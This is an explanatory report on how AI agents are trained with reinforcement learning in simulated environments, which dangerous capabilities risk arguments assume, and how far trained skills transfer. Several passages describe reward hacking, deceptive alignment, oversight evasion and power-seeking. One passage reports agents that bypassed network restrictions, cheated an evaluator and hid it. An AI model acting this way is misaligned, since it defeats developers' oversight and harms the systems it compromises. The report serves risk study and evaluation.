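# How far today's agent training environments produce the capabilities that matter for advanced AI risk

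## How agents are trained in simulated environments

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and seeing the results. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text. Software around the model runs some of that text as commands and passes back the output. AI companies teach models to work this way largely by having them practise in training environments, which are simulated settings such as a code repository, a copy of a website or an invented company. An environment consists of the actions the model can take and the system that responds to them. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores the attempt. The grader is either a program or a second model applying a marking scheme. Reinforcement learning (RL) then makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well.

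Before this stage, a model learns to imitate text that people have written. Practice can then lead it to methods that nobody demonstrated. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on questions with checkable answers, and gave it no worked solutions to copy at this stage. Its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Companies have since extended the method from exam questions to work with tools. Arguments about advanced AI risk mostly concern systems that plan and act for long periods with little supervision, and companies now try to build those abilities in simulated environments.

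### One task from start to finish

In January 2026, Barber and Denain gathered views for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at AI labs and environment startups. Their typical example of an environment is a code repository, frozen at one point in its history, in which some tests fail. The code might handle dates, for instance, and one test might fail because a function gets leap years wrong. The repository sits inside a container, a self-contained bundle of operating system, files and programs that the training software can copy and restart at will.

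The task opens with a prompt. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the model the role of an autonomous software engineer with a reported bug to fix, and lists commands for running something in the shell, editing certain lines of a file, searching the code and submitting. The model answers with a command, perhaps a search for the name of the faulty function. The container runs the search and returns the matching lines, which the model reads before choosing its next action. It opens the file, runs the test to see the error, changes two lines and runs the test again. Fixing one bug typically takes 15 to 50 actions, according to the guide.

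When the model submits, the grader runs one list of tests that failed at the start and another of tests that already passed. Under the usual rule, which *SWE-World* (2026) states explicitly, the score is 1 if every test on both lists passes and 0 otherwise. The second list catches repairs that break something else. But the score doesn't measure whether the new code is readable or easy to maintain, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that among the many solutions that pass, some make better engineering trade-offs than others. An agent can also pass by cheating, for instance by looking up a later version of the repository that already contains the fix.

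It is hard to tell from one score which behaviour to encourage, so the training software has the model repeat the task, commonly 8 to 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the container. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random, according to probabilities it computes. One attempt may fix the leap-year rule while another only hides the error message.

### From scores to a changed model

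A widely used algorithm for the next step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the one that Guo and colleagues used. It compares each attempt with the others in its group and gives it a number, the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that task. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1.5, so the variance is 1.5 / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. A success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the variance this way, dividing by the number of attempts. Some software divides by one less than that, which changes the two values to +1.62 and −0.54 but doesn't affect what follows.

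The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the six failures, in proportion to the advantage. Each adjustment is small. Most versions of the algorithm stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability has risen by more than a fifth. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, for which the upper bound is 0.012. Large changes come from many repeated adjustments. Guo and colleagues trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million scored attempts.

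The method also gives every token in an attempt the same value, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If the agent spends ten of its thirty actions reading irrelevant files and then fixes the bug, the update reinforces the reading as well as the fix. Useful actions are reinforced more than useless ones only because, over many attempts, they appear more often in the successful ones.

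Now suppose that all 8 attempts succeed, or that all 8 fail. Every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the comparison teaches the model nothing. So a task is useful only if the model, as it stands, sometimes solves it and sometimes does not. How often a group contains both outcomes depends on the pass rate and on the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the pass rate is p, the chance of a mixed group of G attempts is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G:

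| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

The lower end of the table fits what practitioners ask for. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They also distrusted tasks at 0% because such tasks may be impossible. At the upper end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. This does not follow from the formula alone, since a task at 70% still produces mixed groups almost every time. The better explanation is that the model has little left to learn from the task, and the computing time can go to something harder.

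Uninformative groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, make training less effective. *DAPO* reports that the share of questions on which every attempt succeeded kept growing during training. When the training system discarded uninformative groups and drew new questions until the batch was full, the score on the mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. *DAPO* added this filter last, after four other changes, and tested it only on mathematics, so the size of the gain may not hold for agents.

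*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that when the number of attempts per task is fixed, filtering discards most hard tasks, and training drifts towards a narrow band of middling difficulty. It proposes making more attempts at the hard tasks. This can help because a rare success gets a large weight in training. A single success in 8 attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while two successes get +1.73 each. Partial credit also helps. If the grader checks ten points separately, an attempt that satisfies five scores higher than one that satisfies three, and the model can learn from the difference even though neither attempt completed the task.

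None of this removes the basic limit that the model must produce better behaviour by chance before training can reinforce it. A task far beyond the model's ability becomes useful only after easier tasks have brought it within reach, or after developers have trained the model directly on a good example (supervised fine-tuning). Developers therefore want tasks at many levels of difficulty, and they need new ones as the model improves, because whether a task is too hard or too easy depends on the model's current ability.

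### What the environments cover, and what they cost

Mathematics and code came first because their graders already existed. A program can compare a number with the right answer, and software projects come with tests. According to Barber and Denain, these are still the most common kinds of task, though one interviewee thought that mathematics might be shrinking. Coding has kept growing. *SETA* (2026) released more than 4,500 environments for command-line work, the largest open collection of its kind, built with a pipeline that turns existing material into tasks and then varies their difficulty. Commercial coding environments have also become more like a programmer's workplace, with an issue tracker and an editor as well as the repository.

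The interviewees expected growth mainly in office work, such as filing an expense report, building a table in a spreadsheet, or updating customer records. To train agents on these tasks, developers build working copies of commercial software. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, an agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. One founder of an environment company explained the choice of work by saying that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

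The interviewees said a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though complex software tasks can in rare cases cost $20,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one person mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack, the office messaging program. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, so spreading that $300,000 over 300 tasks adds about $1,000 to each. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. The computing power for training costs even more. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task from Mechanize, an environment company, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to buy. They also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. These figures are almost a year old and come partly from people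 who sell environments, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Automatically generated environments are cheaper to make, but many do not work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks could be carried out in web environments straight from a language model. An agent that fails a broken task has made no mistake, so the failure is a useless or misleading training signal. Agents learned better when the environments were checked and repaired before training.

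The forecast about office work has held up, and developers now simulate whole firms. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online seller of computer parts, with more than 2,500 linked records (customers, orders, warranties, stock levels) and 23 tools for looking up and changing them. The agent works in customer support. It may have to decide whether a customer can still return a part, or find out why the parts in an order do not fit together. Some timestamps conflict, and searches return at most ten results, with no notice that others have been left out. Domain experts wrote the tasks and, for each, a list of factual points that a good answer must contain. A second model checks the answer against the list, and the training score is the share of points satisfied.

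The training loop is the same as for the repository, with 16 attempts per task, each in its own container. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the open-weight model GLM 4.6 met every point on 36.8% of 150 tasks kept out of training but set in the same fictional shop, up from 25.4%, a gain of about 17 tasks. Its scores on four outside tests of tool use and customer service also rose, by 2 to 7.4 percentage points. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells such environments.

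Newer products go further, recreating specific jobs, companies and even a lawsuit. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a startup that pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration. Plato grades how the agent reached a result as well as the result itself. In the same month, another training company, micro1, said it would spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments. *The Atlantic* has described Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer in an environment from the technology company Turing. According to a summary by the broadcaster WOWO, its invented employees have salaries and personal lives, and such simulated workplaces contain financial records, performance reviews, disputes and gossip. Another environment reproduces a wrongful-death lawsuit against an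 assisted-living facility, with more than 100 documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate.

### Which work gets left out

Environments vary widely, but their prices and the demands of the training loop limit which ones get built. A company will pay for an environment if the work is worth automating. The loop needs many attempts from an identical starting point, so software must be able to reset the setting. Turing's *Structure the next generation of model reasoning* lists environment resets and automatic scoring among the standard features of its products. Scoring must also be cheap and quick because there are millions of attempts to score. Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* turned this last condition into a general rule: how easily developers can train AI on a task depends on how easily they can check the result. A sudoku is good training material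 because it takes a long time to solve but only moments to check, whereas a business strategy may take years to check.

DeepSeek's training already showed this effect. Guo and colleagues made little use of large-scale RL for software engineering because the tests took too long to run. For writing and other general requests, they had no reliable grader, so they used a model's judgement as the score. They did this only for the final 400 steps of one training stage, because longer training taught the model to exploit that judgement. The mathematics and coding run had lasted 10,400 steps. Slow scoring is a particular problem because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. If scoring took one day, 10,400 steps run one after another would take more than 28 years. Developers can partly overlap the steps, but then the model learns from attempts by an older version of itself.

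*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks (standard tests) with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It found that the benchmark tasks also centre on programming, while most employment and economic value lie in other work. This is indirect evidence about training, since benchmarks are not training sets and companies keep most of their training sets private. Even for office work, agents are usually given one task at a time, with nothing carried over from earlier ones. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that when agents had to handle many interdependent tasks at once, as office workers do, the share they completed fell from 16.7% to 8.7%.

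Environments therefore rarely include slow, social and open-ended work, such as winning a colleague's trust over months or choosing a research direction that produces results in two years. Simulation can loosen this constraint, because a simulated business can run through a year in an afternoon and other models can play the customers and colleagues. But the agent then learns what works on simulated customers, and someone has to establish that real customers respond the same way. Including disputes and gossip in a fictional firm's files also does not guarantee that the agent learns to handle them, because training reinforces only what the grader scores, and the grader may score only a spreadsheet.

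The filter does not keep dangerous skills out. Hacking is nearly as well suited to this kind of training as fixing a leap-year bug, because breaking into a computer system is valuable to security firms, a container makes the target easy to reset, and a program can check at once whether the attack worked.

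## What arguments about advanced AI risk assume a system can do

An agent that can break into a computer is not yet a threat to human control. Most arguments about advanced AI risk assume a system that has several abilities at once and also tends to use them against people's wishes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as true. By 2070:

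1. It will be possible and affordable to build systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems without an unintended tendency to seek power than to build ones that have this tendency but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
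5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%. Given the first premise, the other five together therefore had a probability of about 8% (0.05 / 0.65). In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. By these subjective estimates, most of the doubt is about what capable systems would tend to do, how people would use them, and whether anyone could correct the problem in time.

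### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. The system does not have to match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. The definition is broad, so it includes some systems that would not be very threatening on their own.

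A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The Go-playing program AlphaGo also qualifies, but a thermostat does not. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself qualify a language model, because the model isn't using the plan to choose its own actions. The objective can be temporary, so a system that plans only while it has a task still counts.

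Strategic awareness requires a model of the world broad enough to cover the effects of gaining or losing power. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

The argument needs planning and strategic awareness together because it relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system can do little towards its objective once someone has switched it off, and it can usually do more with extra money or computing power. But only a system that can plan and understands this has a reason to act on it. Advanced capability then determines whether people could easily stop it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with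 nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

Carlsmith discussed the objection that much valuable work, such as translation and protein classification, needs neither planning nor strategic awareness. This objection is now weaker for planning, because companies spend heavily on environments in which agents practise multi-step tasks. It keeps some force for strategic awareness, since an agent can file an expense report without considering what a shutdown would mean for its objectives.

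### From broad properties to testable skills

The three properties are too broad to test directly. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed a more specific list of nine dangerous capabilities. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list consists of:

- hacking, including staying undetected inside a network;
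- deception, including keeping track of what to withhold so that a lie holds up;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- political strategy;
- acquiring or developing weapons;
- long-horizon planning, including adapting to obstacles in new settings without much trial and error;
- AI development;
- situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether it is being tested;
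- self-proliferation, which covers breaking out of a local environment, earning money and using it to run more AI systems.

Situational awareness is close to Carlsmith's strategic awareness, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents the two together when it restates Carlsmith's premises. But a model can have one without the other, so each needs its own test. For example, a model might recognise a test from its artificial wording but have no plans that involve power, or it might understand that money is useful but mistake a test for the real world.

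*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Five appear under similar names in Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list: autonomous planning, deception, persuasion, situational awareness and self-replication. The two additions are theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want, and oversight evasion, which means getting around or disabling monitoring. The 2023 list partly covered evasion under hacking and self-proliferation.

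The seven do not include hacking, weapons, political strategy or AI development. Weapons matter mainly when a person misuses a system, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate risk. They do discuss hacking as a way for a system to resist attempts to regain control, and they say that automating AI research could speed up loss of control. The two lists therefore agree fairly well, but this is only modest evidence that they are right, because Yoshua Bengio worked on both publications and the later one draws on the same body of research. Bengio and colleagues also say that experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough, and at what level.

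### How training could produce the wrong goal

A list of skills doesn't explain why a system would use them against people. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) described how ordinary training could produce a system that seeks power. They assumed that the system would learn first by imitation and then by practice, as is usual, but with scores based on human feedback.

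The path to risk begins with reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Supervisors can penalise reward hacking when they see it. But a model with situational awareness could limit its cheating to cases where it predicts that nobody will notice, and penalties for crude cheating would then favour subtle cheating.

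Over many tasks, the model may also learn goals that carry over to new situations. Ngo and colleagues expect training to favour whichever goals go along with high scores most consistently, and they give three reasons why these might be the wrong ones:

- **The scoring makes the same mistake repeatedly.** If supervisors often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, a model may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. In a code repository, "make the tests pass" and "make the code correct" earn the same score until a test is faulty.
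- **The model fixes on the scoring mechanism.** It may learn to raise the recorded number by whatever means. This can happen even if the grader makes no mistakes, because tampering with the record also produces a high number.
- **Something irrelevant happens to accompany success.** In a toy environment, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went on collecting far more than it could use.

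The agent with the keys was still competent in the new setting. If it had merely become confused, more training in planning would probably have helped. But when an agent plans well towards the wrong goal, better planning takes it further from what its developer wanted.

In the last stage, the wrong goal covers long periods and many situations, and power becomes useful for reaching it. A model that understands its own training could then behave well to protect the goal, because high scores make training less likely to change the goal and people more likely to deploy the model. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It would make good behaviour in training weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

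The early stages have experimental support, though much of it comes from simple environments. The later stages were largely conjecture in 2022, and Ngo and colleagues called it an open question how far existing models plan towards goals of their own. A model may also learn good goals alongside bad ones, and the good ones may prevent serious harm. Human feedback is not essential to the path. A program that runs tests can't hold false beliefs as a human rater can, but its tests can miss faults, and training reinforces whatever faults they miss.

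### Capability, disposition and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues separate three conditions for loss of control. Capability is whether a system can do something, disposition is whether it tends to do it, and opportunity is whether people have placed it where it could. Ngo and colleagues mention an AI system for drug development that researchers repurposed to design toxins, which is a clear case of capability without disposition. The system could design toxins, but nothing suggests it would have done so if people had not redirected it.

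Opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources or copy a model's weights to another machine. The same model answering customers' questions in a chat window would not have these opportunities.

Capabilities and dispositions need different tests. Testers measure a capability by trying to get the system's best performance, which is called elicitation. To find a disposition, they have to see what the system does when nobody has asked for the behaviour, which is harder if it can detect that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues suggest the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it has the wrong goals.

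In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but could not yet combine them well enough for loss of control. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also from the panel, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that the three conditions, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue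 it and an environment that allowed it, had all been present in a real system.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the first of these. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They blame poor security and oversight, and want the company held legally liable. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of its motives, since it reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context.

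The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The panel also names overlooked basic security as the immediate lesson. A disposition is a pattern of behaviour, so it doesn't require a humanlike motive. If agents reliably take harmful shortcuts whenever no legitimate route is available, they have a disposition to do so, and the company that trained them can still be responsible for it. But Tucker and colleagues are right that one badly secured setting can't show how general the pattern is. A better test would be to run the same agents with a legitimate route available, or with clearer rules, and see whether the behaviour stops.

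How much better security would help is still disputed. In a passage of its brief that appears in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel worries about improving capability. Better planning can correct an incompetent system's mistakes, but it can strengthen the unwanted behaviour of a misaligned one. The incident also shows that opportunity can arise before a company releases anything, because these agents were still in training and evaluation.

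### The abilities and behaviours to look for

The table combines the three frameworks with the two additions from 2026. Theory of mind is included under deception and persuasion, which depend on it. The last three rows describe dispositions, and the others describe capabilities. Each observation is an example of strong evidence, and weaker evidence may appear much earlier.

| Capability or behaviour | Step of the risk argument that needs it | Observation that would show it |
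|---|---|---|
| Expert work in a field that brings power | The system can compete with skilled people and organisations | It completes new research or engineering projects, unaided, as well as the best specialists |
| Long-horizon planning | It carries a plan through many stages and setbacks | It finishes a project lasting weeks after its first approach fails |
| AI development | It helps to build stronger systems faster than people can understand them | It finds improvements to training that also work in larger models |
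| Hacking | It escapes restrictions or takes over other systems | It breaks into an unfamiliar, defended network without hints |
| Self-replication and acquiring money | It keeps running when people try to shut it down | It earns money, passes identity checks, rents a server and starts a working copy of itself |
| Weapons development | A person uses it to cause mass harm | Novices who have its help complete realistic steps that other novices cannot |
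| Deception, persuasion and political strategy | It gains trust, access or influence | People in a controlled study act on its false claims, even with time to check them |
| Strategic awareness | It recognises that power would help with its objective | Without prompting, its plans take account of shutdown or of extra resources |
| Situational awareness | It behaves well only when it expects scrutiny | Its behaviour changes when the only difference is a sign that it is in a test |
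| Oversight evasion | People fail to notice the problem in time | It completes a forbidden side task while a working monitor raises no alarm |
| Reward hacking | Training reinforces something its developer did not want | It gets full marks for a task it has not done |
| Reward-seeking, a general tendency to aim at whatever the grader is believed to want | Separate tricks become one goal that applies across tasks | It sides with the grader against the user in unfamiliar settings |
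| Power-seeking | A wrong goal leads to conflict with people | It gathers access that its task does not require, or resists shutdown, without instructions to do so |

### Three verdicts on what training has produced

For each row, the evidence can support one of three verdicts. A skill is **trained directly** if graders in training environments reward it. Fixing software bugs is an example, though it is not in the table. A skill has **transferred** if it appears without being rewarded in training. For example, an agent's planning would have transferred if the agent practised only in code repositories but also became better at organising a conference. A skill is **not shown** if there is no good evidence of it.

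No developer sets out to teach cheating, so unwanted behaviour should be classified by what the grader rewarded rather than by what the developer intended. Cheating counts as directly trained in an environment where it earned high scores, and as transferred if it then appears in environments that never rewarded it.

People outside a company can find it hard to tell the first two verdicts apart. Most environments are private, so a skill that seems to have transferred may have been trained in an environment of its own. The model may also have learned it earlier from human writing. The most convincing evidence of transfer comes from testing the same model before and after training on known environments, using held-out environments that developers reserve for testing. A skill may be "not shown" because the model lacks it, because elicitation was poor, or because nobody ran a suitable test.

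If a dangerous skill appears only after direct training, a company can decline to build the environments for it, and a regulator could ask which ones the company has bought. If the skill can transfer from training for something harmless, someone has to test for it even when no one was trying to produce it.

### Different threats need different parts of the list

Misuse can require a model to have only one of the capabilities in the table. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply skills that a model lacks. A criminal who already has a target, servers and a way to collect a ransom may need a model only for the break-in. The human also supplies the harmful goal, so the model needs no bad disposition beyond a willingness to help.

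Loss of control through a system's own actions is more demanding. Bengio and colleagues say it would take several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Suppose a plan has five stages and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the stages are independent and the agent can't retry a failed stage, the plan works about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Because every stage must succeed, a single weak skill can protect people even when the others are strong. But this protection shrinks if the agent can repeat the whole plan. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 98%, so it matters whether people detect a failed attempt and stop the next one, which is why oversight evasion belongs on the list.

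*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another threat, which does not require a scheming system. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another. These social systems now serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of that output. Wages pay for much of that spending. If AI did most of the work, income would go mainly to the owners of capital, and firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would likewise depend less on its citizens.

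Kulveit and colleagues also consider why people might fail to stop this. A firm that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to one that did not, and companies that profited from automation could spend some of that money to influence policy. People might remain rich in absolute terms while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. This could happen even if each AI system did what its designer intended, because the firms using the systems could still be responding to competition.

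For this threat, the relevant skill is doing ordinary work better or more cheaply than people can, which companies aim to train with their office environments. Tests of a single model reveal little about the threat. Shevlane and colleagues left such structural risks out of their framework because these risks depend so much on social and economic forces outside the model. Data on wages, employment and who makes decisions inside firms would be more informative.

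*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI will outcompete people in almost all of society's functions, which would include the slow, social and open-ended work that training environments mostly leave out. If AI remained weak at that work, the people who do it would keep some bargaining power even after software had taken over spreadsheet work.

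## How far trained skills carry over to unfamiliar environments

Training environments leave out most slow, social and open-ended work, so an agent can become good at that work only if skills learned elsewhere carry over. Researchers measure this transfer by comparing how much a model improves in held-out environments with how much it improves in the environments it was trained in.

Mehta and colleagues tested the agent on tasks held out of training, but it had already trained with the simulated shop's tools and records. Holding out the whole environment is a harder test, because the tools, responses and goals may all be new.

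*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) tested the easier kind of transfer, to new games within the same simulator. DeepMind trained agents from scratch, without a language model, in XLand, a three-dimensional playground whose software could generate new terrain and new games. Each of the final agents played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They could then play games that DeepMind had held out, including hide and seek and capture the flag, without further training. These games had the same physics and controls as the training games, so the experiment provided little evidence about how the agents would perform in a different simulator.

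### Training in one environment and testing in four others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, held out whole environments. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and five environments that communicate in text:

- WebShop, an online shop where the agent searches for a product that fits a description;
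- SearchQA, a set of questions to answer with a search engine;
- TextCraft, a game of making items from ingredients, based on Minecraft;
- AlfWorld, a house where the agent finds, heats, cleans and moves objects;
- BabyAI, a grid of rooms where the agent moves about and picks things up.

A fresh copy of each model was trained in one environment with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, and then tested in all five. The table shows the change in score from the untrained model, in percentage points.

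| Trained in | 3B: same environment | 3B: average of the other four | 7B: same environment | 7B: average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

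In unfamiliar environments, the smaller model improved about 7% as much as it did in the environment it was trained in, and the larger model improved about 8% as much. Performance rose in 28 of the 40 comparisons with an unfamiliar environment and fell in the other 12.

Skills carried over much better than average between some pairs of environments. After training in SearchQA, the 7B model's score in WebShop rose from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked the relevant facts out of long results pages. The skill probably carried over because both environments reward good searching.

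Training in BabyAI had the opposite effect on the same model, lowering its WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list, which WebShop doesn't provide. This can't be the full explanation, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. Results for a single pair of training and test environments are best read with caution.

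Transfer also depended on the test environment. Almost any training improved performance in TextCraft and BabyAI, which need little background knowledge. Performance in AlfWorld and SearchQA was harder to improve by training in other environments. AlfWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so an agent that gets the format wrong receives no information about how to correct it.

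Trained skills carried over far better to new tasks in a familiar environment than to unfamiliar environments. When the 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Most of what the models learned there was specific to WebShop.

### Adding more environments

A company trains its agents in many environments, so Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, in all 20 possible orders. The model kept most of what it had learned in the first environment, where its score fell by an average of 2 points during the second stage and by 9 points at most. In the second environment, its final score was on average 2.3 points lower than that of a model trained only there, and it was higher in 5 of the 20 cases. The paper describes these results a little more favorably, as matching or exceeding those from training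 in the second environment alone.

Training in a second environment added almost nothing to transfer. Models trained in two environments gained an average of 3.8 points over the untrained model across the three environments that each had never practised in, compared with 3.4 points after training in one. The order sometimes mattered: training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 16 points higher than the reverse order, perhaps because BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it an easier place to start.

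Mixing tasks from all five environments in one training run worked about as well as training on the environments one after another. This is useful for a developer who wants one model to handle several known settings. It can't show whether mixing improves transfer, because no environment was held out for testing. These experiments also used far fewer environments than the hundreds a large company might buy, and DeepMind's experience with XLand suggests that variety may need to be very large before it helps.

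### Which environments carry over best

Developers often don't know where customers will use an agent, so they want to know which training environments prepare it best. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The four were WebShop and AlfWorld again, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck).

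The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers trained two versions of it before the main experiment. One had a short period of RL in WebShop. The other learned from recorded attempts in WebShop, AlfWorld and SciWorld, including expert demonstrations for SciWorld. RL in one environment then lowered these versions' scores in other environments in 16 of 18 comparisons.

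This fall looks much worse than the small average gains Xi and colleagues found, but the two studies measured somewhat different things. In this study, the models had already learned about some of the test environments during preparation. Part of the fall is therefore forgetting, which can happen even when a new skill would have been useful elsewhere.

The next table covers the version that learned from recorded attempts. Attempt length counts a failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum.

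| Trained in | Text shown per step (characters) | Average attempt (steps) | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| AlfWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu, Guan and colleagues conclude that agents hold up better in other environments when their training environment gives them more information to sift through at each step and its tasks need more planning. Realism mattered less. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, harmed performance elsewhere less than training in AlfWorld's realistic household did.

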